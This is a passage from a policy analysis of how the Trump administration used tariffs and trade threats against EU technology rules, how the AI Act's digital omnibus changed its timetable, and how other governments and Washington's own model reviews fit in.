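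On 24 July, Trump wrote that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" into the "robbing" of American companies, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*. He predicted that the EU would reverse its penalties entirely and that a substantial tariff would follow.

Accounts differ on whether Trump had started an investigation. ITIF welcomed the start of one, while DW (2026) described a threat to launch one. USTR opens Section 301 cases, so a presidential post does not start one. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that a new investigation would take months, but that Trump could turn to a dormant case from his first term on European digital taxes. That would be quicker, though a case about taxes is an awkward basis for retaliating against a fine under competition rules.

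### Steel, supply chains and overcapacity, August to December 2026

On 14 August Washington told the EU to "deliver" on its commitments on non-tariff barriers from the previous year's trade deal. According to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026), the demand was about laws that make large companies responsible for environmental and social harm in their supply chains, rather than about technology. The United States argued that the EU had promised to keep these laws from hampering trade. *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026) described the demand as a threat of action. The EU had already narrowed the laws under pressure from businesses, as Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) noted, but Washington said that this did not go far enough.

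In October the administration returned to Lutnick's bargain over steel, warning again that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and a range of other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. Two people described the warning to POLITICO, whose report Penfrat (2026) quoted on social media. They said the Commission had passed it on to national governments. The Commission declined to comment. The Commission can soften enforcement by itself, but changing the DMA would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

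That month, USTR was also considering whether the EU's carbon import tax harmed American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*.

On 25 November USTR announced its findings on excess manufacturing capacity, calling the practices of 14 economies "unreasonable". The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reported that the proposed duties would keep the 15% cap for the EU and could take effect only after a hearing on 25 January. Unlike the July announcement about Google, these findings came from a completed Section 301 investigation, but they concern manufacturing rather than AI rules.

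The EU may soon test the threat over digital taxes. Two days after USTR's announcement, Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing POLITICO, reported that EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital levy.

### How closely did policy follow the requests?

The table compares the main requests of early 2025 with the steps described above.

| Request | Who made it | What the administration did |
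|---|---|---|
| Use diplomacy against burdensome foreign AI rules | Google, OpenAI, trade associations | Vance criticised them in Paris, but the embassy campaign of August 2025 was against the DSA |
| Put digital or AI commitments into trade agreements | Google, trade associations | Greer says the EU deal promises fair treatment for US digital companies |
| Use economic tools to deter harmful AI rules | Trade associations | It threatened tariffs repeatedly, over platform rules and digital taxes |
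| Resist foreign copyright limits on AI training | OpenAI | Trump defended unpaid training at home, and none of his threats was about the EU opt-out |
| Accept one government's model tests everywhere | Google | None of these steps pursued it |
| Oppose "discriminatory" EU policies | Meta, in public | It threatened retaliation after fines and announced a Section 301 investigation |

Meta came closest to getting what it had asked for, and its request was not specifically about AI. The administration went much further on platform rules than the submissions to the White House had requested. Google and OpenAI had not asked for a 100% tariff, chip restrictions on allies, visa bans or threats against named European firms. The requests specific to AI, such as Google's plan for shared testing, got much less attention.

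Velliet examined posts on X by members of Congress and the executive branch who criticised European regulation between January 2025 and February 2026, and found that more than 60% cited censorship or free speech. She lists the AI Act as an American target alongside seven other laws, proposals and taxes, including data protection and space rules. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) thought that by August 2026 the two sides were gradually moving closer on AI governance even as trust between them collapsed. He traced much of the collapse to Trump's attempt to annex Greenland early that year, not to a dispute over technology.

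The Trump administration may have been quieter about the AI Act only because the EU had not yet fined anyone under it. The angriest American reactions followed fines on Google and X. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so for most of this period Trump had no comparable fine to react to. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test of whether he treats AI rules differently from platform rules.

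Even where policy matches what companies requested, submissions sent in March can't have caused a speech or memorandum in February. Companies may have lobbied in private earlier, and Meta was already publicly complaining about Europe in early February.

The US also opposed European technology rules long before these requests. The Clinton administration campaigned for light regulation of the internet. Barack Obama said in 2015 that the EU's response to Google and Facebook was sometimes disguised protectionism, and the Biden administration tried to slow and weaken European digital laws. Any president might have defended American companies to some extent without being asked. Threats of very high tariffs are more specific to Trump, but he has also made them over steel, forced labour and Greenland.

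The administration's priorities also differ from those of most American technology companies. Velliet reports that Meta and X strongly oppose the DSA, but that most companies care more about the DMA, data protection law and the AI Act, which cost them more. Officials put most of their effort into opposing the DSA and censorship, a cause popular with conservative voters. If companies had been directing the campaign, it would probably have focused more on the laws that cost them the most.

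The administration can also influence what companies and trade associations lobby for. Those seeking something from the White House have good reason to ask for what the president already favours, and the trade associations praised Trump's own first-term agreements in their letter. The administration has also pressed companies to lobby on its behalf. One of Velliet's interviews in Washington suggested that officials could encourage companies to press the Commission over digital rules by hinting that their tariff refunds might otherwise arrive late.

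After the July fine, Google said that it had expressed its concerns and appreciated the administration's "engagement". This confirms that Google and the administration were in contact and shared an aim. Showing that lobbying changed the policy would require further evidence, such as a company's draft that reappeared in an official text or a position that officials reversed after a meeting.

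## How have other governments responded, and have their rules changed?

The EU officially maintains that its digital laws are not negotiable. In the summer of 2025, as Velliet records, two Commission vice-presidents told the European Parliament that this applied to the DSA and the DMA even in trade talks with Washington. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said of environmental and digital rules in general that "Europe will always decide for itself."

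The Commission has since repeated this under more direct threats, though in disputes that were not about AI. In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). The Commission answered that such taxes were "non-discriminatory by design" and that it would "respond swiftly and decisively" if he went ahead (China Daily, *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats*, 2026). In August, when Washington demanded changes to supply-chain laws, the EU replied that its regulatory framework and autonomy were not negotiable (Euronews, *L'Unione europea respinge le pressioni degli Stati Uniti sul commercio*, 2026).

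The EU's actions have been less firm than its words. It kept fining American companies, including a combined €700 million for Apple and Meta in April 2025 and €2.95 billion for Google that September. But Velliet notes that the EU put off the Apple and Meta fines because trade talks were about to begin, and that the trade commissioner held up the Google fine against the advice of the competition commissioner, though that delay lasted only days.

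The EU also made concessions in the August 2025 joint statement on the trade deal. It made a vague promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and agreed not to adopt network usage fees, which European telecom operators want to charge large online services for the traffic they generate.

The EU has also been reluctant to retaliate. When new American tariffs arrived in July 2026, a spokesperson called them "in line" with the trade deal, although a senior member of the European Parliament called them "crazy" (Semafor's *EU stuck between US tariffs and tense trade relations with China* (2026)). A week later the Commission extended the suspension of its own countermeasures against American exports, this time with no end date (European Commission's *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States* (2026)). But a senior official said that month that the Commission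 did not plan to sign any document with new commitments, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Dazi*.

### What the digital omnibus changed in the AI Act

The AI Act is the one disputed law that the EU has substantially amended. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify several digital laws, and the Parliament and national governments dealt with the AI part first. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 29 June. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

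The table compares the original timetable with the one in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the Council of the EU's press release on the final adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
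| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The omnibus also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery law instead. Companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure it was sufficient.

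Some changes gave the Commission more power. Its AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group made both, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. It also supervises AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. OpenAI, which makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, will therefore deal mainly with one regulator rather than 27 national ones. This is more convenient for the company, but the AI Office can inspect its premises and fine it.

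The omnibus changed very little for general-purpose models. It kept the duties on documentation, copyright and safety. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, but companies can still show that they comply by using a code it has assessed as adequate. The omnibus therefore left in place nearly everything that Google, OpenAI and the trade associations had complained about in March 2025.

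### Did American pressure cause the delay?

The best evidence of American influence is a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), shortly before the Commission made its proposal. In it, a senior EU official said Brussels was "engaging" with Washington over possible changes to the AI Act and its other digital rules. The report also said EU officials were wary of provoking the White House and had feared a trade war, or that Trump might cut off weapons or intelligence to Ukraine.

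This confirms that the two sides discussed the AI Act, which is more than the official line on "non-negotiable" laws suggests. It doesn't show what the Americans asked for or whether the Commission changed anything as a result. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reported in March 2025 that politicians who had helped shape the Act already feared a retreat under American pressure. Before the final vote in June 2026, the Greens and the Left went further, saying that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". But they opposed reopening the Act at all, and they gave no direct evidence that American pressure had motivated the change.

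There are at least three other explanations. One is that the EU had decided to cut regulation before Trump returned to office. The Council of the EU traces the omnibus to October 2024, before Trump won the election, when EU leaders called for action on two reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta about Europe's weak competitiveness. The AI changes belong to one of ten simplification packages, and the others cover subjects such as farming, chemicals and defence. This explains why the EU was looking for rules to relax, but not why it delayed these particular duties.

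The second explanation, late technical standards, accounts for the choice. A company that sells a high-risk system needs standards to know, for example, what counts as adequate accuracy or human oversight. These were behind schedule, and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. The omnibus cites these delays as the reason for the new dates. That proves little by itself, since lawmakers were unlikely to cite American threats in the preamble, but it fits what they postponed. They delayed the high-risk duties, which depended on unfinished standards, by a year or more, but not the duties for general-purpose models, which had a code of practice from July 2025. Washington would probably have chosen to delay the general-purpose duties instead, since they matter most to American laboratories.

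Many Europeans wanted the AI Act delayed. Draghi and about 50 chief executives, including those of Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a pause in applying it, as Velliet notes. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed later dates by 569 votes to 45 (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Several of its political groups, from the liberals to the far right, thought the final deal did not simplify the rules enough.

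European demand and American pressure are partly linked, though. The White House has said it wants to cultivate "resistance" within European countries, and Velliet found that far-right members of the Parliament often quote American officials when they attack EU digital law. Most of her examples are about the DSA, and they do little to explain why Airbus or Mistral wanted a pause in the AI Act.

Two further details count against the theory that Trump forced the change. The omnibus did not touch the DSA or the DMA, the laws he had made the most threats over. The relief that would have been most helpful to American chatbot companies also shrank as the text advanced. The draft that the Financial Times saw would have given generative AI systems already on the market a year's grace. The Commission's formal proposal gave them six months to start marking AI-generated content, and the final law gave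 them four.

Late standards and European lobbying were therefore probably enough on their own to delay the Act's high-risk rules. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, or led it to propose bolder changes in its first draft. Velliet concludes that how much each factor contributed is "hard to untangle".

Records of the meetings between EU and American officials would help most in showing whether American pressure influenced the EU. If the Americans asked for a specific change that no European company wanted, and it appeared in the next draft, that would be strong evidence that it did. The date of the decision matters too. If the Commission settled on a delay before it knew the standards would be late, it must have had another reason. Researchers could also compare the ten packages. If the EU was equally generous in relaxing laws that didn't interest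 the US government, American pressure would be less necessary to the explanation.

### Taxes, platforms and AI outside the EU institutions

Trade pressure has more clearly succeeded against digital taxes than against AI rules. According to Velliet, Canada and India have repealed their digital taxes and Brazil has delayed one. At least seven countries, including Switzerland and Liechtenstein, have promised in agreements with the United States not to introduce one.

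She also cites the monitoring group Digital Policy Alert, which counted half as much government activity on digital taxes in the eight months after Trump's February 2025 memorandum as in the eight months before. It also counted a quarter fewer new national restrictions on data flows. These figures are weaker evidence than the repeals, because a comparison of two short periods can't rule out other causes. For example, some countries may have already passed the taxes they wanted.

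It makes sense that governments would give up taxes first, since a finance minister can compare a tax's revenue with the likely cost of a tariff and repeal the tax in one step. The pressure has still failed in several countries. Austria has a 5% tax, France has kept its 3% tax, and Germany began drafting legislation at the end of 2025. China Daily reported that Britain also kept its tax and that Trump never carried out his threats over it.

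| Government | What it did | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, India | Repealed digital services taxes | Tax |
| Brazil | Delayed a digital services tax | Tax |
| Switzerland, Liechtenstein and at least five others | Promised not to introduce one | Tax |
| Poland | President vetoed the national law to apply the DSA | Platforms |
| Japan, South Korea | Signed technology deals with the United States that cover AI policy | AI |
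| United Kingdom | Delayed an AI bill and signed a similar deal | AI |

Britain made the most important choice about AI. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. It also delayed a bill that would have imposed security and intellectual property requirements on AI companies. Velliet interprets the delay as a decision to align with the Trump administration. If so, Britain was probably trying to win favour more than giving in to a threat, because it acted months before most of the tariff threats over digital rules. Delaying a planned bill is also much easier than repealing a law that companies already follow.

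In September 2025 Britain signed a "technology prosperity deal" with the United States that committed both governments to "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". South Korea and Japan signed similar deals. The phrase is so loose that almost any government, including the EU, could say it already complied. The commitment might discourage strict new laws, but it doesn't require any government to repeal existing ones.

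Polish President Karol Nawrocki, a nationalist, borrowed the American argument that the DSA amounts to censorship for his veto in January 2026. He seems to have agreed with Washington, so his veto is poor evidence that tariffs work.

### Objections to trade pressure as a method

One objection is that trade pressure rewards companies with influence in the White House. If the EU cancelled a fine on Google to avoid a tariff, Google would gain but its smaller American competitors would not, and European steelmakers or winegrowers would have borne the risk of the tariff. Defenders can reply that every government speaks up for its own companies, and that a change in the law helps everyone the law covers. The omnibus, for instance, gives Mistral the same extra time as OpenAI. That is a good defence of bargaining over the text of a law, but not of bargaining over individual fines, where the administration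 has put much of its effort.

A concession may also gain a country little. Trump said that his 100% tariffs would "supersede trade deals", including signed ones, and a country that expects this has less reason to make a deal. In practice he has been more predictable. The duties that USTR proposed in November 2026 would stay within the 15% cap he agreed with the EU.

US pressure could also lead Europe to buy less American technology. Velliet reports that "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers, used to be mainly a French ambition and now has much wider support. France and Germany held a summit on it in November 2025. In one poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that the United States might restrict their access to digital services. Members of the European Parliament have also revived the idea of a digital regulator independent of the Commission, which would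 be harder for Washington to influence through trade talks.

This kind of backlash has a precedent. In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. Cameron Kerry, then acting US commerce secretary, recalls that Europeans looked for alternatives to American providers, and that distrust endured even after President Obama reformed the rules (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). The EU's Court of Justice has since struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States.

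Europe has talked about technological independence for years and still depends heavily on American suppliers. Kerry himself thinks that no country, including the United States and China, can build every part of AI alone. It is also hard to separate the effect of digital trade pressure from that of Trump's policies on Greenland and Ukraine. But even a small shift towards European suppliers would cost American companies a lot of money, because the United States sold €178 billion more in services to the EU last year than it bought, according to the EU figure in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

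The most serious objection to US pressure is that it can weaken safety rules that other countries chose democratically. The US government can answer that those rules also bind American developers, who had no vote on them, and that other governments remain free to refuse and accept the tariff. Countries do bargain over each other's regulations in ordinary trade talks. But the size of a steel tariff has nothing to do with whether an AI company should report serious incidents. A government that gives up such a rule to save its steel exports does so for reasons unrelated to whether the rule was good. This harm remains mostly a risk, because the EU has so far kept its safety duties for the most capable models. Britain's postponed bill is the closest to an actual case.

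### Washington's own checks on American models

In 2026 the United States began to do some of what it had criticised abroad. By July, Kerry writes, the administration had arranged voluntary reviews of the most advanced models before release, though only weeks earlier it had firmly opposed any regulation of AI. Negotiations had cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The administration had also told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

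The access order is the easier of the two to defend. Governments have long restricted exports of dangerous technology while asking for open markets in everything else, and the order governed who could use a model rather than how a company must document it. Still, for European customers it was far harsher than the AI Act's routine duties, since a company that meets those duties can sell its model.

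The reviews do more to weaken the American argument. Google had objected to "regulatory checkpoints" on AI development. A government that wants to examine models before release evidently believes that some risks need checking before they reach the public, and the AI Act's testing duties for the most capable models rest on the same belief. Washington can no longer argue convincingly that governments should leave model developers alone, though it can still argue that the EU checks too many things or repeats work that others have done.

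The US government could point out that its reviews are voluntary, while the EU's duties are mandatory. But a company may hesitate to refuse a review by a government that has just cut off another developer's foreign customers.

Google has proposed that a company's home government test its model and that other governments accept the result. This looks more practical now than it did in March 2025, because the US now has a voluntary review. It could spare companies from repeating tests for risks that every government worries about, such as help with cyberattacks. But if the EU accepted the American results, it would be replacing a legal duty with a voluntary test.

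Under Google's plan, Europe would rely on the American government to judge whether a model is safe, but the order to Anthropic showed that the same government may also deny Europeans access to the model altogether. Foreign diplomats had already complained to Kerry about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for testing an earlier Mythos model before general release, because it was at first open only to American participants.

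Kerry would rather have governments review the most advanced models together, through the G7 and the international network of AI safety institutes. Joint reviews would keep the main benefit of Google's plan, since companies would not have to repeat the same test in every market. They would also let European officials see the evidence for themselves. But they would require Washington to give foreign governments early access to models that it has recently tried to keep from their citizens.
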